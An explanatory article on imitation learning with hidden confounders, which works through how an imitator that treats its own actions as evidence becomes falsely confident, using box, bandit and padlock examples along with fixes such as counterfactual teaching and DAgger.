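# Imitating a demonstrator who knows more: hidden confounders and self-delusion

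## What changes when the demonstrator knows more than the imitator

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by copying recorded behaviour. A demonstrator, or expert, performs a task many times while a computer logs the situations and the actions. The demonstrator may be a skilled person, such as a driver or someone steering a robot arm, or another program. A model, called the imitator, learns to produce similar actions in similar situations and later acts in the demonstrator's place. The method suits tasks that people can do but can't easily score. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, use driving as their example: it is very hard to write a formula that grades every situation on the road, and letting a learner experiment in traffic may be unwise, but watching skilled drivers is usually feasible.

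The demonstrator may act on information that the recording leaves out. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) give the example of drivers who know the weather forecast and slow down for ice that nobody can see. If the log doesn't include the forecast, the reason they slowed down is missing too. A model can match the log's statistics perfectly and still drive badly on ice. It can also treat its own actions as evidence about the facts it lacks, an error that researchers call self-delusion.

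### Copying a policy, and the assumption behind it

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given what the actor can see. Behavioural cloning is the most direct way to learn one. It treats each recorded moment as an example labelled with the demonstrator's action, and uses ordinary supervised learning to find the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability, given the recorded inputs. The technique goes back to the 1960s, and *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the core of the large general-purpose models that now control robots.

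Behavioural cloning is an off-policy method: it learns only from the demonstrator's recorded trajectories. An on-policy method also learns from situations that the imitator itself reaches. In DAgger (dataset aggregation), the classic on-policy method, the imitator acts for a while and the expert then supplies the right action for each situation it reached. People usually adopt DAgger to counter drift, in which a clone makes a small mistake, arrives in a situation the expert never visited, makes a bigger mistake there, and moves away from anything in its training data. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) gives the physical example of a robot that has to move objects out of the way, where one different push changes the contacts that follow. Vuorio and colleagues point out that drift occurs even when expert and imitator see exactly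 the same things, so it is a separate problem from missing information.

Most of the field assumes that the demonstrator and the imitator see the same things. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) calls this an unstated assumption. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) states explicitly that the imitator can observe every variable the demonstrator can. With this assumption, cloning has a strong guarantee. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that a perfect clone gets the same average score as the demonstrator, provided that nothing unrecorded influences both the actions and the results, and that the imitator's inputs include every recorded variable on which the demonstrator's actions directly depended. The guarantee holds for any scoring rule, even one that nobody has written down, which is a large part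 of the appeal of copying.

The assumption can fail by accident, as with the forecast, but engineers also break it on purpose. Swamy and colleagues note that a common method is to train an expert in simulation, with full access to the simulator's state, and then have it teach a learner that gets only part of that information. This method has worked for self-driving cars and walking robots, so imitation can succeed even when the learner has less information than the expert. But the guarantee no longer holds, and how well the learner does depends on the case.

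### Two boxes, a prize and a frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a minimal example in which the assumption fails. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert is told where the prize is and opens that box. A log records which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert was told.

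Write Θ for the box that holds the prize, A for the box that the player opens and O for what comes out, with small letters for particular values. The rules of the game are then:

- P(θ) = 1/2 for box 1 and for box 2
- P(a | θ) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise
- P(prize | θ, a) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise

Half the entries in the log read "box 1, prize" and the other half read "box 2, prize". No entry contains a frog, because an expert who knows where the prize is never opens the box with the frog.

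Suppose a sequence model, which predicts each item from the items before it, learns this log perfectly. Before the expert moves, the model has to average over the two possible tips:

P(a) = P(a | Θ = 1) P(Θ = 1) + P(a | Θ = 2) P(Θ = 2) = 1/2

After the expert opens box a, only one location of the prize fits what has happened. Bayes' rule gives

P(Θ = a | a) = P(a | Θ = a) P(Θ = a) / P(a) = (1 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1

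and so the model predicts the outcome with certainty:

P(prize | a) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

These numbers are the best predictions of the expert's behavior that a bystander can make without hearing the tip. The bystander doesn't know which box the expert will open, but can predict that it will contain a prize.

Now the expert leaves and the model plays. It has no tip, so it draws its box from P(a), which amounts to tossing a coin. The program appends the chosen box to the sequence, just as it would an expert's choice, and has the model predict what comes next. The model again returns P(prize | a) = 1 for either box, although a player who tosses a coin will find the frog half the time.

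### Seeing a choice and making one

The model mistakenly treats its own action as evidence about where the prize is. In the log, the opened box shows where the prize was because the expert knew the location and chose accordingly. But the model's choice was determined by a coin toss, so it gives no information about the prize.

A causal diagram shows the difference. It has one node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In this game the arrows run from Θ to A (the tip determines the expert's choice), from Θ to O, and from A to O. Θ is a confounder because it influences both the action and the outcome, and it is hidden because the record leaves it out. More generally, a hidden confounder is any unrecorded variable that influences both the demonstrator's action and something else that matters, such as the outcome or the recorded inputs.

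Information about A can reach O by two routes. One is the arrow from A to O, the real effect of opening a box. The other runs backwards from A to Θ and then forwards to O, and statisticians call it a back-door path because it enters A through an arrow that points into it. Conditioning on A means updating on it as evidence about everything that may have caused it, which opens both routes. An intervention, written do(a), sets the action from outside. To compute its effect, one deletes the arrows that point into A and leaves the rest of the diagram alone. The action is then evidence about its effects but not about its usual causes, so the probability of each arrangement of the boxes stays at 1/2. The prediction becomes

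P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

where the sum runs over both values of θ. This is the back-door formula. It differs from the earlier calculation only in the weights: it uses P(θ), the chance of each arrangement before anyone acted, where conditioning uses P(θ | a). Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score, avoids the mistake by construction. Its equations treat the action as a setting from outside and not as a random event with causes of its own.

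The error occurs even when the expert is imperfect. If the expert opens the wrong box one time in ten, conditioning gives a 90 per cent chance of a prize, while the true figure for a coin-tossing imitator is still 50 per cent. If the expert guesses, both figures are 50 per cent. The false certainty therefore grows with the quality of the demonstrator's information, which is a problem because people look for well-informed demonstrators.

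A longer log would not solve this problem. In a different game, the host waits to hear which box the player picks and then puts the prize in it. The arrow between Θ and A now points the other way, so an uninformed player wins every time and P(prize | do(a)) = 1. But in both games, the log shows the player picking each box half the time and always getting the prize. More entries would sharpen the estimates of P(a) and P(prize | a), which were already correct, but would not let us tell which game produced the log. Ortega and colleagues conclude that, in general, the bias remains however much data there is and however expressive the model is. Removing it requires knowing the causal structure or getting another kind of data.

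In on-policy learning, the expert comments on situations that arose from the imitator's own choices. When there is a hidden confounder, these comments not only correct drift but also supply a kind of data that recordings lack. Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings alone can suffice in theory in a narrow case, if the hidden fact stays fixed throughout each demonstration, if there are infinitely many demonstrations of infinite length, and if every pairing of situation and action keeps recurring in each. The imitator can then work out from each recording how its particular world behaves. The frog game doesn't meet these conditions, because each play has a single move and the expert never opens the wrong box.

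Giving the model the tip removes the problem completely. Once the model has Θ, the action adds no information about it, so conditioning and intervening give the same answer: P(prize | θ, a) = P(prize | θ, do(a)). The imitator opens the right box, predicts a prize and gets one. Nearly the same thing happens whenever the ordinary inputs are rich enough to reveal the hidden fact, and Ortega and colleagues accept that, for this reason, self-delusion may be only a small problem in many practical domains. The danger is greatest when those inputs reveal little about the hidden fact but the expert's actions reveal a lot.

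### Four ways the missing information does harm

The frog game combines two kinds of harm that are worth separating, and it leaves out two more.

An imitator that knows less than the expert makes worse choices. The expert wins every time because it has the tip, while the imitator wins half the time, which is the best any policy can do without the tip. The imitator learns the expert's behaviour averaged over the facts it can't see. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same result for language models that learn from a teacher given extra material. The student can at best match the teacher's average, and training the student further can't remove the remaining gap.

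Averaging the teacher's actions can also make the student much slower than its missing information requires. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) puts a student in the middle of a strip of cells, with a goal at one end or the other. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student sees only nearby cells, and since the teacher goes left in half the examples and right in the other half, the student learns to step left or right at random until an end comes into view. If the strip reaches ten cells each way and the student can see one cell away, this takes 81 steps on average. Choosing one direction and sticking to it brings an end into view in nine steps, and a student that turns round if that end is empty reaches the goal in 28 steps at most. The student could have followed this better policy, but it can't learn it by averaging the teacher's actions.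 *RAIL* (2026) restricts the teacher, during its own training, to information that the student can also recover. Presumably the teacher then loses some of its advantage, but the student can copy what it demonstrates.

False confidence is a different failure, and it can occur even when the choice itself is as good as possible. In the frog game, a coin toss is the best available policy, but the model's forecast is still wrong, and this does damage once another decision relies on it. Suppose the model is offered a ticket that costs 90 cents and pays a dollar if its chosen box holds the prize. If it uses P(prize | a) = 1, it will buy the ticket every time and lose 40 cents on average. The same error is more dangerous in the self-driving car example of Vuorio and colleagues. Human drivers go fast when they know there is no ice, so the car could infer from its own speed that there is no ice. When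 a program chooses repeatedly and gets feedback, each choice can bias the next in this way.

An expert who already has the relevant information also never shows how to find it. Zisselman and colleagues tested this by withholding information from the demonstrators. People steered a robot arm to push pegs into matching holes, either with a full camera view or with the hole masked, so that they had to feel their way in. The recordings kept the unmasked images in both cases, so the clones received the same kind of input and only the human behaviour differed. After training on square and star-shaped pegs, the clones were tested on two unfamiliar shapes, a plus and an ellipse. The clone of the fully sighted demonstrators succeeded in 20 and 17 per cent of attempts, compared with 100 and 96 per cent for the clone of the "blindfolded" ones. Each shape was tested only two dozen times, but a gap that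 large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The same team found a similar pattern in maze games. Players who saw the whole maze needed about 29 steps on average, and players who saw only their immediate surroundings needed about 52. The clones of the restricted players did better on new mazes. They still did better when the experimenters added enough recordings from the fully sighted players to equalise the total number of steps, so the benefit did not come simply from having more data. But when the experimenters degraded the camera image so badly that the demonstrators failed 42 per cent of the time, the clone became unreliable as well.

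These clones had full information, so the experiments separate the effect of not searching from the effect of missing information. *Look Before You LEAP* (2026) reports a case that combines the two. A model that answers questions about images learns from a teacher that is given a crop of the relevant part. The student gets the whole image, which includes everything in the crop, but it may not be able to make out the same detail. It can learn the teacher's answers, but it gets no examples of noticing that it needs a closer look or working out where to look, and its use of tools declines during training.

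The remaining harm comes from misleading inputs that the imitator does have. Tagor and colleagues simulate an ant-like robot that walks through a maze. The expert sees which way the robot's body points. The imitator lacks that input but has a compass, whose reading depends on both the body's direction and the wind. The wind also affects how hard the goal is to reach. The compass reading and the expert's turns are correlated in the demonstrations, so an imitator that uses every available input learns to turn with the compass, and walks into walls when the wind changes. On their mazes and related tasks, methods that ignored the causal structure almost never succeeded. The team's own methods, which leave out inputs like the compass, reached about 90 per cent of the expert's success rate on average. These methods need a causal diagram, from which a graphical test identifies the inputs that are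 safe to use and a related test determines whether imitation can be guaranteed to work at all.

### Facts the expert saw and disturbances the expert did not see

In that maze, the expert knows the tip about the prize but does not observe the wind. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) divides confounders hidden from the imitator into two kinds, according to whether the expert can see them. Expert-visible confounders are usually called privileged information. Expert-hidden confounders affect the expert's actions without the expert seeing them, and act as noise that contaminates the record.

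Air fares can have both expert-visible and expert-hidden confounders. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) describes an airline whose staff set profit margins, and a program that learns to set prices from past fares. The staff know about seasonal patterns and special events that the data leave out, so these are expert-visible confounders. Operating costs also affect the final price, but the staff don't know them when they set the margin, so these costs are an expert-hidden confounder.

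If a fare rose because of a festival, the staff made a good decision for a reason missing from the record, and the imitator should try to recover that reason, for instance from recent price movements. But the imitator should not copy the part of a rise caused by costs the staff had not seen, because it reflects no decision about the margin. Looking at recent weeks can make this harder, because costs that stay high also affect earlier prices, and a clone that reads the history will learn to continue the disturbance as if it were policy. Shao and colleagues show that a clone with access to the history learns the expert's average response plus whatever part of the noise the history predicts. Without further assumptions about how the noise behaves over time, the imitator cannot use the record to distinguish the two kinds of rise.

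## A five-armed bandit and a model that takes its own choices as evidence

The frog game ends after one move, so the model's false certainty can distort a forecast but can't affect a later choice. In a longer game the error can reinforce itself, because each choice shifts the model's beliefs and those beliefs determine the next choice. Ortega and colleagues demonstrate this with a bandit, a set of slot-machine arms with unknown payout rates.

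The bandit has five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. Each arm is equally likely to be the best one, and the best arm stays the same throughout a game. An expert who knows which arm is best pulls it with probability 0.6 in each round, and pulls each of the other arms with probability 0.1. The log contains the pulls and the payouts but doesn't identify the best arm. An imitator trained on this log plays new games and chooses each pull using only the pulls and payouts so far.

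Unlike a player in the frog game, this imitator can gradually learn from the payouts what the expert already knows, which is which arm is best. If it uses the payouts properly, it ends up playing as well as the expert.

### One update by hand

Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 first and wins nothing. Before the pull, the probability that arm 3 is best was 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4.

An imitator that conditions on its own pull treats it as if the expert had made it. The expert pulls arm 3 with probability 0.6 if it is best and 0.1 if it isn't, so the pull multiplies the odds by 6. A loss has probability 0.25 if arm 3 is best and 0.75 if it isn't, so the loss divides the odds by 3. The new odds are

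1/4 × 6 × 1/3 = 1/2

which is a probability of 0.33. The imitator's belief in arm 3 has gone up from 0.20 to 0.33, although all it has learned about arm 3 is that it failed to pay.

An imitator that treats its pull as an intervention leaves out the factor of 6. Its odds become 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, and its belief falls to about 0.08.

The imitator copies the expert's policy averaged over its beliefs, so it pulls an arm with probability 0.1 plus half its belief in that arm. Both imitators start with a 0.20 probability of pulling arm 3. After the loss, the probability of pulling it again rises to 0.27 for the conditioning imitator and falls to 0.14 for the intervening one.

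When the imitator treats its own choices as evidence, each pull multiplies the odds of the chosen arm against any other by 18 if the arm pays and by 2 if it doesn't. Both numbers are greater than 1, so an arm's odds rise every time the imitator pulls it, even if it never pays.

### Twenty rounds with and without the error

Ortega and colleagues print three games for each kind of imitator, with the arms numbered so that arm 1 is always the best:

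| Treatment of past pulls | Arms pulled in rounds 1 to 20 |
|---|---|
| Conditioning | 34333 33333 33333 33333 |
| Conditioning | 21212 11111 11111 11111 |
| Conditioning | 55222 25241 22222 22225 |
| Intervening | 14431 11531 11411 11111 |
| Intervening | 54534 53323 11155 11111 |
| Intervening | 21115 45414 51111 14111 |

All three intervening imitators settle on arm 1. Two of the conditioning imitators settle on a wrong arm, and the one that sticks with arm 3 wins only five times in twenty rounds.

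The two calculations can differ widely, as they do in the game where the conditioning imitator settled on arm 2. In the first ten rounds, it pulled arm 2 five times and won twice. It pulled arms 1 and 4 once each and won both times. Conditioning on this history gives a 98 per cent probability that arm 2 is best. Treating the same pulls as interventions gives arm 2 less than 5 per cent, and arms 1 and 4 about 41 per cent each. The imitator went back to arm 2 for the next nine rounds.

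These games are more repetitive than the stated rules would lead us to expect. No arm's probability can exceed 0.6, so nineteen pulls of one arm in twenty rounds should happen in fewer than one game in a thousand. Presumably the program behind the table used a more consistent expert than the text describes. Vuorio and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained a recurrent neural network, which has a memory, on the same bandit, and it learned almost exactly the policy given by the conditioning formula. It predicted the expert's pulls well in the expert's own games, but played much worse than the expert when it chose the arms itself. A shortage of data can't explain this result, because they generated new demonstrations for every training step.

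The intervening imitator's rule is a version of Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the general method, which is to work out from the data so far how probable each possible task is, draw one task at random with those probabilities, and act as if it were the real one. In the bandit, the imitator draws an arm according to its current beliefs and then behaves as the expert would if that arm were best. This gives the same action probabilities as averaging the expert's policy over the beliefs. The imitator also explores sensibly without anyone designing it to, because it keeps trying an arm while that arm remains plausible, and the payouts show whether it is best.

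Ortega and colleagues derive Thompson sampling, often introduced as a heuristic for balancing exploration against reward, from two requirements: the imitator should copy the expert, and it should treat its own actions as interventions. The rule doesn't improve on the expert. Even when the imitator is certain of the best arm, it pulls other arms 40 per cent of the time, as the expert does, and wins 55 per cent of its rounds, compared with 35 per cent for random play.

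### Two ways to weigh the same history

Swamy and colleagues trace the difference to what each method assumes about who played the earlier rounds. Let θ be the best arm, a the pull in a given round and o the payout. In a game that the expert plays, nature picks θ, the expert picks each a with a probability that depends on θ, and the machine returns each o. Bayes' rule then gives the off-policy posterior:

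P(θ | history) ∝ P(θ) × product over rounds of [P(expert pulls a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)]

In a game that the imitator plays, each pull depends only on the history. Its probability is therefore the same for every value of θ, and it cancels when we scale the probabilities to sum to 1. This leaves the on-policy posterior:

P(θ | history) ∝ P(θ) × product over rounds of P(o | θ, a)

The pulls still matter here because they determine which payouts the imitator observes, but they no longer count as evidence about θ. The off-policy formula is also a correct posterior when the expert has played every round so far, which is true for a clone only in its first round.

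Systems can make the same mistake when they learn from logs that include the final score and then choose actions by conditioning on a high score. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is an action, so it shouldn't count as evidence about hidden facts. Suppose drivers who made a trip in record time did so because the roads were empty. A model that conditions on a record time will drive as if the roads were empty, whatever the traffic is like.

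### When a wrong belief sustains itself

Swamy and colleagues use "latching" to mean that the imitator repeats an early action indefinitely despite contrary feedback. They describe when this happens in their simulations but don't give a formula. The following derivation uses only the two posteriors. It does not appear in their paper or in Ortega and colleagues' paper.

Let K be the number of arms, e the probability that the expert pulls a wrong arm, and f the probability that the feedback is false, meaning that the best arm looks bad or a wrong arm looks good. Define

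R = (1 − e)(K − 1) / e

S = (1 − f) / f

Under the off-policy posterior, pulling an arm multiplies its odds by R. Good feedback then multiplies them by S, and bad feedback divides them by S. In the bandit of Ortega and colleagues, e = 0.4 and f = 0.25, so R = 6 and S = 3.

Now suppose that the imitator has become almost certain of a wrong arm. It pulls that arm with probability p = 1 − e, and the best arm with probability q = e/(K − 1). We can follow the logarithm of the odds for the wrong arm against the best one:

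- A pull of the wrong arm adds ln R. Its feedback is usually bad and subtracts (1 − 2f) ln S on average.
- A pull of the best arm subtracts ln R. Its feedback is usually good, which subtracts another (1 − 2f) ln S on average.
- A pull of any other arm leaves these odds unchanged.

The average change per round is therefore

D = (p − q) ln R − (p + q)(1 − 2f) ln S

The ratio p/q equals R, and (1 − f)/f equals S. Substituting these and dividing by p + q gives

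D / (p + q) = [(R − 1)/(R + 1)] ln R − [(S − 1)/(S + 1)] ln S

The two terms are the same increasing function, applied to R and to S. If both ratios are above 1, D is positive exactly when R > S. This means a wrong belief sustains itself when the expert's choices carry more weight as evidence than the feedback does.

In the bandit of Ortega and colleagues, R is twice S, and the odds for a wrong arm grow by a factor of about 1.7 per round. The belief would fade only if the feedback were false less than one time in seven. With an expert who errs 10 per cent of the time, R rises to 36 and the threshold falls to one time in 37. So a better demonstrator makes latching more likely, as the frog game would suggest. We can use the condition to predict whether an imitator will recover from a wrong belief, but not how often it will form one.

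Swamy and colleagues simulated both posteriors with five arms, over a grid of expert error rates and feedback error rates. For each setting, they ran 100 games of 2,000 steps and checked whether the learner was still making more mistakes than the expert at the end. The on-policy learner matched the expert except where the feedback was wrong exactly half the time, which made learning impossible. The off-policy learner matched the expert only on one side of a sharp boundary in the grid. Beyond it, the learner could pick an arm at random, repeat it for the whole game and succeed only one time in five. It tolerated a wider range of feedback error rates when the expert was noisier.

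The derivation explains both findings. A small drift in either direction compounds over 2,000 rounds, so a slight change in either error rate can reverse the outcome. Raising e lowers R, so the learner can tolerate more bad feedback. The simulated learners also sometimes pulled an unintended arm, which weakens latching and should move the boundary a little (for e = 0.4, from one false signal in seven to roughly one in five).

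### Long games and running robots

The same paper proves a more general long-run result for tasks in which the hidden fact stays fixed throughout an episode. It makes three main assumptions. The history must eventually reveal enough to evaluate actions as well as if the fact were known. Some policy that uses the history must be able to match the expert in the long run. And an expert who took over after a mistake must be able to recover while losing only a limited amount of reward. Under these conditions, on-policy training can bring the average reward per step as close to the expert's as we like. Early mistakes have little effect on the average over the whole episode, because the learner makes them for only a limited time.

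For off-policy learning, the guarantee is much weaker because the bound is the sum of all the errors since the start, which can grow without limit even if the error at each step shrinks to zero. The paper's example is a walker near a cliff who steps off at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). The risk at each step shrinks toward zero, but the walker is certain to fall eventually and earns no reward afterwards. This example has no hidden fact, so it illustrates the weakness of the off-policy guarantee, not self-delusion. The theorem does not imply that cloning always fails, and cloning works in many of the simulated bandit settings.

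Harder tests of the idea used two simulated robots that had to run at a target speed. HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged runner. Its expert knew the target speed, while the learner knew only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Ant has four legs, and its learner found out the target speed only at step 200. The experiments compared behavioural cloning with DAgger, training each method on either the current state alone or the last five states and last four actions.

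On both robots, adding history made the clones worse on average, even though history contains clues about the target speed and should have helped. History did not make DAgger worse, and DAgger eventually predicted the expert's actions better with it than without. Each method had only four training runs. DAgger also got about 200 expert-labeled trajectories beyond the 25 demonstrations, so the gap between DAgger and cloning partly reflects more data. That doesn't affect the comparison of each method with and without history, which matters more here.

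Vuorio and colleagues found a similar pattern on a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls might be swapped, and on their own versions of HalfCheetah and Ant. Clones with memory did much worse than a learner that was given the hidden fact, but DAgger came close to that learner on all three tasks.

In theory, a learner can also do well by practising in the environment without asking the expert anything. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) does this by training a classifier to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's and rewarding the learner when the classifier mistakes one for the other. The theorem of Swamy and colleagues covers this kind of method, but when Vuorio and colleagues tried GAIL, it beat plain cloning only on the lander. It failed on the bandit because, for any fixed reward, some policy that always makes the same choice is optimal, while the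 expert deliberately varies its pulls.

### Counterfactual teaching

Ortega and colleagues propose a training procedure that produces the intervening policy directly. They call it counterfactual teaching, because the expert says what they would have done in the imitator's place. Each training game goes as follows:

1. The trainer draws a hidden fact, such as the best arm, and tells the expert but not the imitator.
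2. The imitator assigns a probability to each action the expert might take, then draws its own action from these probabilities.
3. The imitator's own action goes into the game and into its memory.
4. The expert, who knows the hidden fact and the history, names the action they would have taken. The imitator's penalty is −log of the probability it gave to that action.
5. The trainer discards the expert's action, the environment responds to the imitator's action, and the next round begins from there.

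The imitator can also learn to predict the environment's responses in the ordinary way, which the paper calls factual teaching. If the trainer adjusts the whole network at once, it must treat the sampled action as a fixed input so that the training signal doesn't flow back through the action.

We can see why this works by counting. In 100 training games where the imitator opens with arm 3, that arm is best in 20, because the opening doesn't depend on the hidden fact. The imitator loses in 5 of those 20 games and in 60 of the other 80. The expert therefore comments on 65 games with the history "arm 3, loss". It recommends arm 3 again in about 3 of the 5 where that arm is best and 6 of the 60 where it isn't. That is 9 out of 65, or 14 per cent, which matches the intervening calculation.

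In 100 recorded games where the expert opened with arm 3, that arm is best in 60, because the expert tends to choose the best arm. The expert loses in 15 of those 60 games and in 30 of the other 40, and returns to arm 3 after 12 of these 45 losses, or 27 per cent. A clone learns this frequency, which is correct for the expert's games but wrong for its own.

This procedure closely resembles DAgger, which repeatedly adds the expert's labels to the original demonstrations and retrains the imitator on both. But DAgger's designers were concerned with drift and didn't consider hidden facts. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 result that DAgger's apparent advantage over cloning disappears if the learner can represent the expert's policy accurately. With a hidden confounder, the advantage remains because the recorded frequencies are wrong for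 the learner's purposes.

Viano and colleagues identify another reason to ask the expert, unrelated to hidden facts. A small network may be able to estimate how good each action is even if it can't represent everything the expert does. They prove that such a learner can succeed by interacting with the expert, and that without stronger assumptions, learning from recordings alone can require more data as the number of possible situations or the complexity of the expert's behaviour grows.

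Counterfactual teaching requires the expert to be available throughout training, which is easy if the expert is a program in a simulator and difficult if it is a person. In robotics, the expert is often a program. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* describes a system called VIRAL that uses cloning and DAgger to transfer skills from a humanoid controller with full information to one that relies on cameras. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) also reports benefits from imitating a privileged expert online rather than from recordings.

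The procedure also doesn't teach the fastest way to find the hidden fact. Vuorio and colleagues note that this might require active exploration, and an expert who already knows the best arm has no reason to recommend exploring. *Racing the Clock* (2026) addresses this problem by changing what the expert knows. It studies robots that search a building for an object, and compares teachers that know exactly where the object is with teachers that plan a room-to-room search under uncertainty.

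### What recordings leave out

Suppose we try counterfactual teaching from a recording in which the expert opened with arm 1, and the imitator draws arm 3. We can penalise the imitator for the low probability it gave to arm 1, but we can't continue teaching from there, because the recording doesn't include the reward arm 3 would have given or what the expert would have advised afterwards.

Continuing with another recording, one in which the expert did open with arm 3, switches the imitator into a different population of games. Arm 3 is the best arm in 20 per cent of the games where the imitator chooses it, but in 60 per cent of the recordings that begin with it. Even a data set that contained every possible sequence of pulls and payouts would have this flaw. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called imitation from such recordings an open problem and said that any solution would need assumptions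 about the hidden variables.

The bandit meets those assumptions. The hidden fact stays fixed and the expert occasionally pulls every arm, so a long enough recording reveals each arm's payout rate. Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings suffice in this narrow case. Their method estimates the payout rates and the expert's policy for each recording. During a new game, the imitator weights each recording by how well its payout rates explain the payouts so far, ignoring how well its expert's policy explains the pulls. It then acts according to the weighted average of the experts' policies. With unlimited data, this is exactly the intervening policy.

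Their more practical method lets the imitator explore the environment but doesn't require an expert to answer questions. A network learns to infer the hidden fact from how the environment responds to the imitator's own actions. Those actions don't depend on the fact, so the network can't learn to use them as evidence of it. The researchers then apply this network to the expert's recordings, label each recording with the inferred fact, and clone the expert's behaviour given that label. The method matched DAgger on two of three simulated control tasks and came close on the third.

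Stored data can also work if the person who supplies the answers didn't produce the histories. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on many small tasks. Each example paired a history of actions and rewards from one task with the best action for that task. They prove that the resulting model performs Thompson sampling if whoever generated the histories chose actions using only the observable past, a condition they call compliance. In theory, the model is then the same whether the histories come from random play or from another learning algorithm. On five-armed bandits, it performed about as well as hand-designed Thompson sampling. The method requires someone to know the best action in every training task.

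The team also trained a model on histories that included expert play, which violates compliance. That model did better when its test histories also contained expert play. In those tests, the good actions in the history came from someone who knew the answer, so the model was right to treat them as evidence.

More recent work on recordings adds other assumptions or other data:

- *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) assumes that the learner has noisy measurements of the hidden state, and that this state affects the expert's actions one step later.
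- *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* allows hidden variables that change during an episode and that the expert knows only in part. This is more realistic than a fixed best arm, but the history has to reveal what the expert knew.
- Tagor and colleagues rely on a causal diagram, and their most successful methods also collect new experience in the environment. Cloning that used the diagram but no new experience reached 89 per cent of the expert's success rate in a medium-sized maze, 71 per cent in a large one and 31 per cent in a longer task with a humanoid robot. They attribute the decline to ordinary drift.
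- *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) changes how the recordings are made, by mixing random actions into the demonstrator's behaviour.

Random actions weaken the link between the hidden fact and the pulls, but they also make the demonstrations worse. In the bandit of Ortega and colleagues, the condition R > S implies that a clone's wrong beliefs would fade only if random pulls replaced more than three sevenths of the expert's choices. If they replaced half, the demonstrator would pull the best arm only 40 per cent of the time, and a clone that had identified that arm would pull it equally often. Marking the random pulls in the log would help, because a learner could then use them as interventions and copy only the expert's choices.

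### When the error is small

Vuorio and colleagues varied how consistent the expert was and how reliably the best arm gave a reward, to find where self-delusion becomes negligible in the bandit. The conditioning imitator did as well as the expert only where the expert's choices were noisier than the rewards, which agrees with the condition derived above.

Even on-policy training works only if the history contains some lasting information about the hidden fact. Swamy and colleagues exclude tasks in which the fact changes at every step and shows up in only one observation. In such tasks, a longer history doesn't help because past rounds reveal nothing about the present one.

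Many real tasks probably lie between these extremes, and a task's position can shift within a single episode. Vuorio and colleagues warn about hidden facts that always influence the expert but affect the environment only in some situations. Ice on the road is one example, since it barely changes how a car moves on a straight stretch. Until the car brakes or turns, a conditioning model has almost no evidence about the ice except the car's own speed.

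## A padlock and an expert who never has to search

The bandit expert sometimes pulls a wrong arm, so the log contains failures and shows what the expert did next. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) introduces a game whose log contains no failures. A padlock has 15 switches and opens when all of them match a secret code. The switches start in random positions, and the player flips one per turn. The first ten bits of the code are the same in every game, and the last five are chosen at random for each game. The experts know the whole code, so they flip only the switches that are wrong and need at most 15 moves. The log records the starting positions, the flips and the opening of the lock, but not the code.

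A small transformer trained on this log can learn the ten fixed bits. It can't learn the other five, but it learns that whenever a player flips one of those five switches, the switch ends up in the right position, which is true of experts. When the model plays, it has to guess which of the five to flip, and it then treats each guess as evidence that the switch needed flipping. After guessing, it predicts that the lock will open.

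Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a smaller padlock that has three fixed bits and three unknown ones. Suppose the unknown switches start at 000 and the model flips them in turn to 100, 110 and then 111. It then predicts with almost complete confidence that the lock will open. But the lock stayed shut at the first three settings, which leaves five possible codes, so the true chance is one in five. The log also contains no example of what to do after a wrong combination, because no expert ever had to try a second one.

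### Retraining on real outcomes

The proposed fix is to train the model on games it plays itself. Douglas and colleagues sampled the model's own moves, marked a game as a failure if the lock did not open, and trained the model on these games for another 2,000 steps. For comparison, they trained a second model from scratch for 4,000 steps on games with random moves.

| Training data | Delusion measure | Success rate |
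|---|---|---|
| Expert games | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then the model's own games | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Random games only | not reported | 0.05% |

The delusion measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's forecast that the lock will open and the true chance. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero when they agree. A model that gave a 100 per cent chance to an event with a true chance of 25 per cent would score 1.386. A score of 0.177 would correspond to the same forecast for an event with a true chance of 84 per cent.

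So most of the false confidence disappeared, but the model hardly played any better. A player who sets the ten known switches and then flips each of the other five once tests six of the 32 possible combinations and opens the lock about 19 per cent of the time, slightly more often than either version of the model. A player allowed 31 flips at that stage could test every combination. Douglas and colleagues expect a retrained model to try more combinations when asked for a success, but a gain of less than one percentage point is weak evidence that it did.

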